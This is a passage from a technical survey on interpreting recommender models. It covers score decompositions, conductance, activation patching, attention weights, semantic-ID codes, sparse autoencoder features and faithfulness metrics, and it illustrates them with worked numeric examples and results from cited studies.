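| Separate penalties on user and item vector lengths | No | Yes |
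| Item vectors of length 1 throughout training | No | Yes |
| Penalty on absolute values of coordinates | No | Generally no |

The layers of neural collaborative filtering (NCF) don't fix the axes of its embeddings, because the first weight matrix can undo any rotation of the embeddings. Even a fixed axis needn't correspond to a recognisable feature such as a genre.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends focusing on quantities that such changes do not affect. A history item's total attribution is one, because it sums over all the coordinates. The square root of the sum of the coordinates' squared values is not, since for the two terms above it is 0.64 before the rotation and 0.90 after it.

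### Branches and layers

The full version of NCF has two branches, the entry-by-entry product of the embeddings and the stack of layers. A weighted sum joins them, so the raw score, before the final squeeze into the range from 0 to 1, splits exactly:

raw score = product branch + layer branch + constant.

We can use the same split to find which branch puts one item ahead of another. If item X scores 0.3 higher than item Y, the product branch might contribute 0.5 to the difference and the layers −0.2. These contributions may change between training runs, because both branches can learn that an item is popular and different runs may store popularity in different branches. *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* describes both branches of the NCF model it tests but gives no separate results for them.

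Because of a transformer's residual connections, the vector at the last position is the latest item's embedding (plus its position embedding) plus the outputs of all the layers, if we ignore normalization. SASRec's score is the dot product of this vector with the candidate's embedding q, so it also splits:

score = h₀·q + h₁·q + h₂·q + …

Here h₀ is the embedding part and h₁, h₂ and so on are the layers' outputs. Each term measures a layer's direct contribution, but not its indirect effect through later layers, which take its output as part of their input.

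Layer normalization complicates the sum. It replaces h with

g ⊙ (h − mean of h) / σ + b,

where σ is the standard deviation of h's coordinates, and g and b are learned vectors. If we hold σ at its actual value, everything else is linear and the terms still add up, with one extra term for b. But σ depends on all the layers together, so the terms don't predict what happens when one layer disappears.

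Suppose h₁ = (1, −1, 0, 0), h₂ = (0, 0, 1, −1) and q = (0, 0, 1, 0), with no other parts, every entry of g equal to 1 and b equal to 0. Then σ is 1 and the score is 1, all of it from h₂. Removing h₁, which contributes zero, lowers σ to 0.71 and raises the score to 1.41. This effect matters less for rankings, because σ is the same for every candidate. When b is 0, a change in σ alone can widen or narrow the gaps between a user's scores but can't change their order.

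Kozaki, Sakurai and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Dominance as a Structural Account of Last-Item Reliance*, split the output of SASRec's attention block by position in the history. Their block normalizes after adding its input back:

LN(Attn(xᵢ, X) + xᵢ) = Σⱼ Fᵢ(xⱼ).

Fᵢ(xⱼ) is what position j contributes to the output at position i. The mixing ratio is the combined length of the contributions from other positions divided by the combined length of all contributions. For example, if attention draws equally on the latest item and one earlier item, the ratio is 50%. Adding the latest item's own vector back raises its contribution from 0.5 to 1.5, and the ratio falls to 25%.

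Kozaki and colleagues found a sharp fall of this kind in trained models and link it to SASRec's heavy reliance on the latest item. On sparse datasets, SASRec's accuracy barely changed when all the earlier items were shuffled, but dropped sharply when the last item was shuffled too. On MovieLens 1M, shuffling the earlier items reduced accuracy moderately, and shuffling everything reduced it much more. Neither kind of shuffling mattered on Steam and Diginetica, where order carries little information.

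Kozaki and colleagues then weakened the added-back input in the trained model without retraining it. Mixing rose and reliance on the last item fell steadily. The model also recovered some correct recommendations it had missed, in cases where the vector at an earlier position already ranked the right item first. This is better evidence than the ratio alone, although they present it as a sensitivity test, not as proof of a cause.

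The mixing ratio describes a vector rather than a particular candidate's score. If the latest item contributes (3, 0) and an earlier one contributes (0, 1), the ratio is 25%, yet a candidate at (0, 1) gets its whole score from the earlier item. To explain one candidate's score after a single block, it would be better to take the dot product of each item's contribution with that candidate's embedding.

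Attention layers usually have several heads, which compute separate sets of weights. *Facet-Aware Multi-Head Mixture-of-Experts Model with Text-Enhanced Pre-training for Sequential Recommendation* (2026) changes SASRec so that each head scores every item separately, using its own part of the item's embedding. A developer can then read each head's score directly. The paper hypothesizes that heads may capture facets such as genre or cast.

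*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) trained a linear classifier on a sequential recommender's hidden vectors to distinguish histories of popular items from histories of obscure ones. Accuracy approached 100% and was higher in later blocks. Popularity is therefore easier to read from later blocks, but the classifier's accuracy doesn't show how much the recommender uses that information to compute its scores.

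### Conductance

Conductance extends integrated gradients to hidden units. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, follow the same straight path from a reference input to the actual one. At each point, they multiply the score's sensitivity to a hidden unit y by the rate at which y is changing:

conductance of y = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) (dy/dt) dt.

A unit's conductance measures how much of the change in score passed through that unit. The conductances of all units in a layer add up to the difference between the score and the reference score.

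A common shortcut estimates a unit's effect by multiplying its value by its gradient, but this can badly overstate the effect. For example, if a unit's value y rises from 0 to 1.1 and the score is max(y − 1, 0), the score rises by only 0.1. Conductance gives that figure, while the shortcut gives 1.1.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested how well conductance matched the effect of switching off filters (groups of units that respond to the same pattern) in an image network. The correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.92 for the shortcut. They argue that this test favours the shortcut because switching off one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. When they switched off the filters with the highest conductance, the network's prediction changed after an average of 3.7 filters out of 5,484.

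A tutorial from Captum, an open-source attribution library, applies conductance to DLRM, a recommender that estimates whether someone will click on an advertisement. DLRM turns each of 26 categorical inputs into an embedding and 13 numerical inputs into a single vector of 16 numbers. It then takes the dot product of every pair of these 27 vectors and passes the 351 products, along with the vector from the numerical inputs, to its upper layers.

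Across 497 advertisements with predicted click probabilities above 0.999, almost all the products either raised the prediction or had no effect. This is partly because the tutorial chose advertisements with such high predictions. The all-zero reference has a prediction of 0.2, so each advertisement's attributions must add up to about 0.8.

In the last hidden layer, 24 of the 256 units had zero conductance for all 82 advertisements in another sample, and 45 others never had positive conductance. The tutorial suggests that removing the 24 would make the model miss fewer clicks, but it gives no measurements. If those units have no effect, removing them can't change the predictions for these advertisements. Removing the 45 would probably raise predictions, so the model would miss fewer clicks but produce more false positives.

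### Switching a component off or replacing it

A more direct test is to switch off a component and recompute the scores. The two standard ways to do this, as described in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), are to set the component's output to zero or to its average value. The two methods measure different things. Suppose a user's first coordinate is 0.5 and the average over users is 0.45. For an item at (1, 1), setting the coordinate to zero lowers the score by 0.5, the full amount it contributes. Setting it to the average lowers the score by 0.05, the difference between this user's coordinate and the average.

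The Captum tutorial also switched off parts of DLRM. Setting all 26 embeddings to zero pushed all 497 predictions below 0.5, while setting the 13 numerical inputs to zero left 99% of them above 0.5. The tutorial concludes that the categorical inputs carry the main signal for clicks. This may well be right, but the comparison is uneven. Zeroing the embeddings wipes out all 351 dot products, because each involves at least one embedding, while zeroing the numerical inputs affects only 26 of the products and the 16 numbers passed on directly.

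Other researchers adjust sparse features instead of removing components. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) scales features linked to gender, and *From Insight to Intervention* (2026) turns down features linked to popularity.

Activation replacement, usually called activation patching, swaps in a value from another input. *MechIR* (2025) describes it for search engines, and the same three passes would work for a recommender:

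1. Run the model on user U and save its internal values.
2. Run it on user V and record the score gap between two items.
3. Run it on V again, but replace one component's output with the value saved from U.

The result is the share of the difference between the users that the component carries:

share = (gap after replacement − V's gap) / (U's gap − V's gap).

If the gap is 0.3 for U, −0.1 for V and 0.2 after the replacement, the share is 75%. Two unrelated users differ in many ways, so it would be more informative to compare one user's history with the same history with a particular film blanked out.

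No published study seems to have applied activation replacement to a recommender. The method also has known weaknesses. Suppose two components carry the same signal and the score is min(1, y₁ + y₂), with y₁ and y₂ both 1 for U and both 0 for V. Copying either value from U to V raises V's score to 1, so each component appears to carry 100% of the effect. Copying either value from V to U leaves U's score at 1, so neither component appears to matter.

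*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that replacing one component at a time can miss much of how components act together. When the output is a cubic function of the components and the connections between them are affine (linear plus a constant), single replacements can't detect 30% of the dimensions of this class of functions for two components, or 71.4% for five. Replacing components in combination would help, but would require many more runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) adds that a replacement can activate a previously inactive parallel pathway, and that researchers rarely state their assumption that this doesn't happen.

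### Attention weights as explanations

An attention layer computes a weighted sum Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a vector calculated from history item j. The weights αⱼ are never negative, add up to one, and take no extra computation to obtain, so people understandably read them as a list of reasons for the recommendation.

One objection is that an attention weight doesn't reflect the vector it multiplies. Suppose one film has weight 0.7 and vector (0.1, 0), and another has weight 0.3 and vector (1, 0). For a candidate at (1, 0), they contribute 0.07 and 0.3 to the score, so the second film contributes over four times as much with less than half the weight. The weights also have no sign, so they don't show when a heavily weighted film lowers the score. They also leave out the input that the block adds back to the attention output. Kozaki and colleagues point out that attention weights usually change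 smoothly from one position to the next, whereas SASRec's reliance on past items drops abruptly beyond the most recent one.

Defenders of attention weights usually argue that the weights are part of the computation, so they may be informative in some models, even if not in all. *Pay Attention to Attention for Sequential Recommendation* (2024) cites work that proposes tests for whether and when attention can serve as an explanation. Another response is to multiply the weights by their gradients, which adds the direction of the effect.

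Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is Not the Only Choice*, tested attention in a recommender that uses paths through a graph, such as from a user to a product, to its brand, to another product. They compared the attention weights with counterfactual weights, which measure how far the score falls when a small, learned change disturbs a path. Over ten training runs, only 16% of the sampled paths had stable attention weights, while all had stable counterfactual weights. When they added an irrelevant path, the attention weights did not distinguish it from the others.

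Neither result settles whether attention describes a given model correctly. If two training runs produce models that rely on different paths, a correct explanation should differ between them too. A high weight on an irrelevant path could also be accurate, since a bad model may rely on that path.

In a more direct test, they fed only the selected paths back into the recommender and measured the squared error between the new and original scores. The counterfactual columns show the results of disturbing a path's vector and of replacing items along the path.

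| Data | Random paths | Highest attention | Counterfactual, vector | Counterfactual, items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon instruments | 0.998 | 0.661 | 0.333 | 0.261 |
| Amazon automotive | 0.630 | 0.656 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Amazon toys | 0.337 | 0.263 | 0.056 | 0.004 |
| MovieLens | 0.492 | 0.045 | 0.006 | 0.0007 |

Attention was clearly informative on MovieLens but no better than chance on the automotive data. The counterfactual methods did better everywhere but sometimes kept more paths, for example 37 compared with 30 on the instruments data when replacing items.

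Results from other recommenders are also mixed. ACCENT's attention baselines produced fairly reliable but longer explanations. In the benchmark by Pandey and colleagues, attention traced through the layers ranked the items in one transformer's history almost backwards, while gradient-weighted attention was reliable on shorter histories. Pandey and colleagues also found that integrated gradients shortened SASRec's histories better than traced attention in all four comparisons, across three datasets. Raw attention weights are therefore a poor default, and a developer who wants to use them should first check them by masking.

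### Crediting the codes of an item

Most generative recommenders predict an item's codes, together often called its semantic ID, in order. The item's log-probability is therefore an exact sum over positions:

log P(item) = Σ log P(code at position l | history, earlier codes).

Suppose item X's codes have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and item Y's have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. If both start with the same code, the first position doesn't affect the difference in their log-probabilities. X's log-probability is then 0.105 higher than Y's, because the second position adds 0.693 and the third subtracts 0.588.

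Each code may not have a meaning of its own, such as the second code standing for a brand. Hadad, Roitman and Shapira (2026) tested this in *Not All Branches Are Equal*, using Amazon beauty products with four codes each. They measured the average cosine similarity between products whose codes matched in particular positions. In one analysis, it was 0.758 for products that shared only the first code, 0.874 for the first two and 0.920 for the first three, compared with 0.554 for all pairs.

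In another sample, products that shared the last three codes but not the first had a similarity of only 0.582, barely above the sample's average of 0.570. Products that shared just the first code had a similarity of 0.740. A later code has little meaning without the codes before it because it describes what they left over. In the example, we can say that the second code favours X among items with the same first code, but not that the user likes whatever "code 2" represents.

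The codes are also partly arbitrary. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Semantic IDs*, reordered the fields of product descriptions without changing any words, for instance by putting the title before the description. The text encoder still matched the reordered text to the same product about 99% of the time, but on average 38.4% of products received a different code sequence. Across eight ways of making codes, the share ranged from 14.0% to 73.5%. As with rotated embeddings, the credit given to a particular code can depend on an irrelevant choice made before the recommender was trained.

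The sum over positions can also fail to explain the list a user sees. Generative recommenders usually find items with beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the most probable partial sequences after each code. Suppose the search keeps one sequence, item X's two codes have probabilities 0.4 and 0.9, and item Y's have 0.6 and 0.5. X is more probable overall (0.36 against 0.30), but the search drops it after the first code and recommends Y.

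Wang and colleagues examined products that users chose next and that a separate recommender ranked in its top ten. Beam search in TIGER, a widely used generative recommender, could still reach only 29.9% of them after the third code. Some of the rest may have had low probabilities in TIGER, since the two models can disagree. Either way, explaining why an item is missing requires a record of the step at which the search dropped it.

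## Sparse autoencoders: naming the features inside a recommender

Single coordinates of a hidden vector are poor units for an explanation because training usually doesn't fix the directions of the axes. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each hidden vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as horror films. If all the hidden vectors are rotated together, the features can be rotated with them without changing the amount of each feature.

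### How the method works

The first step is to run a trained recommender on many users and save a hidden vector h for each one. The recommender's parameters stay fixed from then on. The second step is to train an encoder and a decoder:

a = max(0, Wh + c)

ĥ = Da + b.

The vector a contains one activation per feature, and none of them can be negative. Each column of the matrix D is a feature's direction. Training minimises

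‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second pushes most activations to zero. The last step is to find the users or items with the highest activation for a feature and see what they have in common.

For example, two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) can rewrite the user vector from the worked example:

(0.5, 0.4) = 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.2 × (1, 0).

An encoder that computes 1.25h₂ and h₁ − 0.75h₂ gives exactly these two activations. A real autoencoder would have hundreds of other features, nearly all of them zero for this user.

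Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, give a reason to expect a user's vector to be a weighted sum of vectors for different behaviors. Suppose 70% of a shopper's purchases come from owning a dog and 30% from having a baby. If the model averages the vectors of purchased items, the user's vector will be close to 0.7 times the average dog-product vector plus 0.3 times the average baby-product vector. The argument needs extra assumptions for transformers, and it is only a conjecture for models such as SASRec that read the user's vector from the last position.

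### Keeping most features inactive

The penalty on the sum of activations, called an L1 penalty, also shrinks the activations that stay above zero. If a vector lies 0.5 along a single feature and λ is 0.1, the best activation is 0.45 instead of 0.5.

A common alternative, TopK, keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. This fixes the number of active features, but a feature that never reaches the top k gets no training signal and stays "dead". RecSAE, an early use of sparse autoencoders on recommenders, adds a second loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders*).

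*Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (Arviv, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) instead combines the L1 penalty with a second penalty that pushes each feature's average activation towards a small target. *From Knots to Knobs* (Spišák, Peška and colleagues, 2026) compares TopK with the L1 penalty across 288 autoencoders. TopK kept more accuracy for the same number of active features, while small errors in setting the L1 penalty's weight, λ, could ruin either the sparsity or the reconstruction.

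Squared error weights every direction equally, although some matter more for the ranking. Arviv and colleagues therefore also penalize the squared difference between the recommender's original scores and the scores it computes from the reconstructed vectors. Without this term, the top-30 lists from the reconstructed vectors matched the originals poorly, but weighting it too heavily made the features harder to interpret.

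### The main studies

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) took vectors from inside a transformer rather than from the point immediately before the scores. They used BERT4Rec and GPTRec, which is very similar to SASRec. Spišák and colleagues used ELSA, a linear autoencoder, and MultVAE, a variational one. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* uses a nested design in which the first five features alone must reconstruct the vector, then the first ten, and so on up to fifty. This encourages broad early features and more specific later ones.

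| Study | Recommenders and data | Vectors read | Features (active at once) | Training loss | Measure of interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Matrix factorization, LightGCN, SASRec, TiMiRec; groceries, films, music, Yelp | User vector before scoring | 1,024 (8) | Squared error, dead-feature term | Whether labels predict new activations |
| Klenitskiy and colleagues | GPTRec, BERT4Rec; films, music | First transformer block, every position | 2,048 (about 102) | Squared error, L1 | Correlation with genres |
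| Spišák and colleagues | ELSA, MultVAE; films, songs | User vector between encoder and decoder | 8,192 (16) | Squared error or cosine, small L1 | How few features respond to a tag |
| Arviv and colleagues | Matrix factorization, NCF; films, music | User and item embeddings | 22 or 70 | Squared error, score error, L1, activation target | Share of top items that fit the label |
| *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* | Matrix factorization; fashion | Item embeddings | 50 | Nested squared errors, score error, L1, activation target | Similarity of top items |

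The feature counts for Spišák and colleagues come from their labelling test. The number of active features that counts as "sparse" varies widely here. Klenitskiy and colleagues describe vectors of 64 numbers with an average of 102 active features, so the average description is longer than the original vector.

### Naming a feature

In RecSAE, a language model receives five cases in which a feature is highly active and labels the feature with what they share. To test the label, the language model then uses it to distinguish five other highly active cases from five inactive ones. For SASRec on the grocery data, 157 of 1,004 distinct labels scored at least 80%.

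Some of these successes could be luck. If the language model guessed at random on each of the ten cases, about 56 of the 1,024 features would reach 80%. The 157 labels are well above that, but matrix factorization on Yelp had only 63. Three experts rated the match between labels and items at 3.89 out of 4 on average, but they saw only labels that had already scored above 80%, so their rating is little evidence about the other features.

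This test also leaves out moderate activations. Arviv and colleagues measured what share of a feature's top items belonged to the genre named in the feature's label, and that share often fell as they included more items.

| Label | Recommender and data | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | Matrix factorization, MovieLens 1M | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Crime | Matrix factorization, MovieLens 1M | 80% | 75% | 52% |
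| Comedy | NCF, MovieLens 1M | 90% | 75% | 66% |
| Country | Matrix factorization, Last.FM | 100% | 90% | 56% |
| Country | NCF, Last.FM | 100% | 75% | 40% |

They attribute some of the decline to missing tags and ambiguous genres, which is plausible for crime films. But they also call the country features nearly perfect, which is true only of the first ten artists.

Tests over the full range of activations are more informative. Wang and colleagues divided a feature's activations into ten levels and checked whether the model's top recommendation fitted the feature's label at each level. On MovieLens, the fit generally improved at higher levels, and it was well above the overall average whenever the feature was active.

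Klenitskiy and colleagues correlated activations with genres across all items. For GPTRec on MovieLens 20M, the best feature for each genre had an average correlation of 0.44, ranging from 0.71 for horror to 0.29 for crime. The best single coordinate for each genre averaged 0.20. The comparison favours the features somewhat, because it picks from 2,048 features but only 64 coordinates. A linear classifier trained on the genre labels averaged 0.7, so the vectors contain more genre information than any single feature captures.

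Some features were narrower than a genre. One responded mainly to Japanese animation and another to the *Star Wars* series, while others responded almost entirely to a single film.

Measures of interpretability can also give conflicting results. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* scores a feature by how similar its top items' embeddings are. The scores ranged from about 0.075 to 0.201, and a feature that a language model had labelled as women's clothing scored only 0.076. Its items shared a category, but their embeddings in the recommender were far apart.

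### From a feature to a score

When the score is a dot product with an item's embedding q, it splits exactly:

score = Σⱼ aⱼ (dⱼ · q) + b · q + e · q.

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, b is the decoder's constant, and e is the part of the vector that the autoencoder did not reconstruct. For the score gap between two items, q is the difference between their embeddings. In the worked example, b and e are zero.

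| Feature | Activation | Added to X's score | Added to Y's score | Added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.41 | −0.11 |
| (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

The first feature adds more to X's score than the second does, but it adds even more to Y's. The second feature puts X ahead, so even an accurate label for the first would be a poor explanation of why X outranks Y.

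The sum is not exact if the vector passes through more nonlinear layers before scoring, as it does in NCF or after the first block of GPTRec. In those cases, a developer has to either use gradients or change the activation and recompute the scores.

Luo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Vocabulary Is Already Here*, divide score gaps between named features in a recommender designed for the purpose. Each item's code is a list of features with relative strengths. An item's score is the log-probability of its features minus

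β (1 − Σᵣ √(q̂ᵣqᵣ)),

where q̂ᵣ and qᵣ are the predicted and actual strengths at position r. If the predicted strengths are 0.64 and 0.36, an item with the same strengths has no penalty, while one with the two reversed has a penalty of 0.04β. Each feature contributes its own term, so the difference between two items' scores can be split by feature.

These features come from a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model, so their labels describe the text about an item. They can explain a recommender built around them, but not the internals of an existing one. The same is true of the features in *SAERec* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which come from a language model's embeddings of reviews.

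### Changing a feature and watching the ranking

To test a feature's effect, researchers change its activation, decode the result and put the new vector back into the recommender. In the example, setting the second feature to zero gives the vector (0.3, 0.4), and X's score falls to 0.3, below Y's 0.41. Doubling the first feature gives (0.8, 0.8), which also puts Y ahead, by 0.82 to 0.8, even though the first feature adds the most to X's score.

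Wang and colleagues multiplied each SASRec feature by −10 or 10 wherever it was active. The table shows how often the property in the feature's label appeared in the top ten recommendations, and the average for the properties in other features' labels.

| Data | Own label: unchanged | ×−10 | ×10 | Other labels: unchanged | ×−10 | ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 30.1% | 9.3% | 43.2% | 7.2% | 6.7% | 6.9% |
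| MovieLens | 35.7% | 3.8% | 47.5% | 2.9% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| LastFM | 23.3% | 11.2% | 32.3% | 4.0% | 4.3% | 4.0% |

The effects are clearly in the expected direction, but even before any change, most lists lacked the property that the active feature was supposed to represent. The stable averages for other labels may also hide large changes that cancel out. In Klenitskiy and colleagues' experiments, strengthening a feature for children's films made dramas, thrillers and crime films rarer, and strengthening the fantasy feature brought in more adventure films.

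Klenitskiy and colleagues also found that setting a feature anywhere between −2 and 2 usually lowered NDCG, a measure of ranking accuracy, and catalogue coverage by less than 10%. Values beyond 5 could lower both much more. Setting the science fiction feature to 5, higher than most values in real data, filled one user's whole list with science fiction.

Spišák and colleagues blend the user's activations with a chosen feature:

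new activations = (1 − α) × user's activations + α × chosen feature.

The user's activations are first scaled to add up to one. With ELSA and α = 0.1, recommendations remained relevant and moved towards the chosen tag. Boosting the feature that best represented a tag worked better than boosting the one most exclusive to it. For MultVAE, boosting the most representative feature failed completely because many tags shared the same one. Yet MultVAE's features had scored as the most selective on one of the study's measures, so a good interpretability score doesn't guarantee control over recommendations.

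In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, women's products made up 53% of the top 50 recommendations for a sample of 50 users. Multiplying six features linked to women's fashion by 1.5 raised this to 54%, and halving them lowered it to 52%. The lists kept about 97% of their items. Such small shifts are weak evidence of these features' specific effect without a comparison to six random features.

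*From Insight to Intervention* includes that kind of control. It creates artificial users whose histories contain only very popular or very unpopular items, then finds the SASRec features that differ most between the two groups. Its method, PopSteer, turns down the features linked to popular items and turns up those linked to unpopular ones. One control adds random noise to the same features, and the other makes equally large adjustments to random features. The table shows the share of the catalogue that appeared in at least five users' lists.

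| Data | PopSteer | Noise in the same features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 56.5% | 47.4% | 47.9% |
| BeerAdvocate | 29.4% | 21.3% | 24.1% |
| Yelp | 35.9% | 33.7% | 34.0% |

PopSteer and the noise control were run at settings that lowered NDCG by at most 10%. The results on the first two datasets are good evidence that the choice of features matters. The advantage on Yelp is small, and with a stricter threshold for choosing features, random features did slightly better, at 34.5% against 34.1%. *From Insight to Intervention* nevertheless describes PopSteer as consistently better.

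### What the reconstruction leaves out

A small reconstruction error can change a ranking. If the autoencoder in the example could use only one feature and kept the first, it would reconstruct (0.3, 0.4). The missing part has a tenth of the original vector's squared length, but without it Y outranks X.

Researchers usually test a sparse autoencoder by putting its reconstructed vectors into the recommender and measuring the recommender's accuracy. With eight active features, SASRec's NDCG@10 fell by 7% on MovieLens and 24% on LastFM. Wang and colleagues call performance "largely stable", which is too generous for LastFM. They also point out that users still get recommendations from the original vectors. Those recommendations therefore don't get worse, but the features can't explain the part of the score that they leave out.

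More active features preserve more of the recommender's accuracy but make the explanation longer. On MovieLens 25M, ELSA kept 87% of its NDCG with 8 active features and 94% with 32. Replacing squared error with a cosine-based loss raised the 94% to 97%, because ELSA compares vectors by angle. The same change badly damaged MultVAE, which depends on distances as well as angles. In Klenitskiy and colleagues' tests, about nine active features explained 68% of the variance and lowered NDCG from 0.100 to 0.087, while 102 explained 96% and lowered it only to 0.098.

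PopSteer's autoencoder came closer, lowering NDCG on MovieLens 1M only from 0.1204 to 0.1202. But two equally accurate models can still produce different recommendation lists, so for explanations it is safer to compare the lists directly, as Arviv and colleagues did, and to report the leftover term e · q alongside the features.

### Would another run find the same features?

The user vector in the example also equals 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1). This version also has two active features and no error, but X's whole score comes from one feature. An L1 penalty would favour the first version, whose activations add up to 0.7 instead of 0.9. Under TopK alone, the two versions are equally good for this user, although other users' vectors might determine which one the autoencoder learns.

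Klenitskiy and colleagues found that average genre correlations varied between training runs, so they averaged five runs for each setting. Runs with similar averages could still have learned different features. A direct test would match features from two runs by their directions or activations and count how many appear in both.

One interest can also split into several features, each active for a different group of users. Kozaczuk and colleagues suggest merging features that have similar directions or tend to be active together. They tested whether sparse autoencoders could recover known interests, using 100,000 artificial shoppers with two to six of 75 interests each. A language model wrote each shopper's purchase history, and the average of the products' text embeddings became the shopper's vector. The autoencoders recovered most of the interests and outperformed older methods such as principal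 component analysis.

The same experiment addresses a more serious objection, that a plausible label may be little evidence that training found anything. Korznikov and colleagues had found that, in language models, autoencoders whose feature directions stay random can match fully trained ones on standard measures. Kozaczuk and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with a nearly frozen version and found that the two were not equivalent when the number of features was moderately large. This helps answer the objection, but the experiment averaged product vectors, which guarantees an additive structure that the method assumes and a real recommender may lack.

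### Does steering explain the original ranking?

Steering can work with a feature that had no part in the original recommendation. Spišák and colleagues note that an editor could boost a David Lynch feature for a user in whom it had zero activation. The new list might well contain Lynch's films, even though the feature contributed nothing to the old one. Arviv and colleagues made Bob Dylan appear in the top 30 for metal fans by strengthening one feature in his item vector. This shows how to promote Dylan to metal fans, but their original lists had other causes.

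Setting an active feature to zero comes closer to measuring what it contributed to a recommendation. In Klenitskiy and colleagues' study, one user's list contained only science fiction films. Setting the science fiction feature to zero removed only some of them, so other parts of the vector must have supported the rest. Setting it to −2 removed them all, but activations in the trained autoencoder are never negative, so that result doesn't measure the feature's original contribution.

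A direction can also steer well without being a unit that the recommender uses. For science fiction, action and fantasy, the linear classifier's directions changed genre shares about as much as the autoencoder's features did. They worked better for children's films and worse for westerns.

Interventions are still useful for catching wrong labels. In BERT4Rec, the feature that best matched westerns had a correlation of only 0.16. Strengthening it barely changed the number of westerns recommended but added many more war films, and Klenitskiy and colleagues concluded that the autoencoder had not learned a meaningful feature for westerns.

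## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

Fidelity, or faithfulness, is how well an attribution matches what the model does. An explanation can look sensible and still have little to do with why the recommender chose an item. Randomization tests can show that an attribution depends on training, but not that it identifies the items that influenced the recommendation. To check that, researchers usually mask the identified items and see how the recommendation changes.

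### Four masking measures

Barkan and colleagues proposed masking measures for recommenders in the 2024 paper that introduced LXR, which trains a second network to choose history items. Let x be a user's history and E the set of items an explanation names. Then x∖E is the history with those items hidden, and x_E is the history with only those items left. If f is the score of the recommended item, four common measures are

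POS@K = 1 if the item is still in the top K for x∖E, and 0 if it has dropped out

DEL = f(x∖E) / f(x)

INS = f(x_E) / f(x)

CDCG = 1 / log₂(1 + the item's rank for x∖E).

A good explanation has a high INS and low values of the other three metrics. CDCG is 1 if the item stays first, 0.63 if it falls to second and 0.29 if it falls to tenth, so it also detects falls within the top K.

In the worked example, the frozen encoder scores X at 0.5 and Y at 0.41. The table shows the results of testing each history item as a one-item explanation for X, with K = 1.

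| Item named | X's score when hidden | POS@1 | DEL | INS | CDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.167 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.333 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A and B tie on POS and CDCG because hiding either one puts Y first, but A does better on DEL and INS. DEL and INS add up to 1 in every row because this encoder is linear and gives X a score of zero for an empty history. In a neural network they need not add up to 1, so the two metrics can favour different explanations.

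### Shorter explanations and longer lists

The original versions of these measures hide the history in steps, starting with the items the attribution ranks highest, and average the results over all the steps rather than fixing the size of E. *Refining Fidelity Metrics for Explainable Recommendations* (Baklanov, Bogina and colleagues, 2025) identifies three faults in this procedure.

The test mixes items that support the recommendation with items that count against it. Once the supporting items have gone, it starts hiding items that were lowering the score, so the score can rise again. The average therefore depends partly on how a method orders items that nobody would include in an explanation. The test also averages over the whole history, although users see only a few reasons. And it hides fixed percentages of the history, so the first 10% is two films for one user and thirty for another.

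Baklanov and colleagues instead test a fixed number of the most relevant supporting items, which also makes it harder to score well by naming more items. When Nguyen and colleagues tested explicit sets of films with matrix factorization on MovieLens 1M, LXR's sets pushed an item out of the top five in 76% of cases and ACCENT's in 15%, but LXR hid 10.8 films on average, while ACCENT hid one. Two methods for graph-based recommenders did best on the larger datasets by removing tens of thousands of interactions, too many to be useful as an explanation.

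Many tests evaluate explanations for only the first item on the list. In *Beyond Top-1*, presented at RecSys, Mohammadi, Peintner and colleagues (2025) examine inconsistencies in such evaluations. They tested how including more of the top k recommendations affects the consistency of the measures, and how the size of an explanation affects an explainer's results. In the description of their code, *CE4RS-Eval*, they call size a key determinant of explanation quality.

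Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether hiding one set of items could remove all of the top three or top five recommendations. The methods mostly ranked in the same order as when they explained one item at a time. On a small Amazon fashion dataset, however, CLEAR, a method for graph-based recommenders, came second for single items but second to last for whole lists. CLEAR ran out of memory on the two larger datasets, so we don't know whether its rank would also drop there.

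### The SPINRec benchmark

Barkan and colleagues used both the averaged and the fixed-length measures to compare SPINRec with nine other methods. Plain path integration (PI), one of these, is SPINRec without its sampling of other users' histories. SHAP4Rec and DeepSHAP approximate Shapley values. LIME-RS and LIRE fit a simple linear model to the recommender's scores for altered histories. The simplest method ranks history items by their cosine similarity to the recommended item, without hiding any of them.

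The recommenders were matrix factorization, a variational autoencoder and NCF, all in versions that take a user's history as input. The data came from MovieLens 1M, Yahoo Music and Pinterest, with 80% of users for training and 20% for testing. Each explanation was for a user's top item. The table gives POS@5 on MovieLens, where lower is better. The first three columns are averages over the whole history, and the last two are results for the autoencoder with a fixed number of films hidden.

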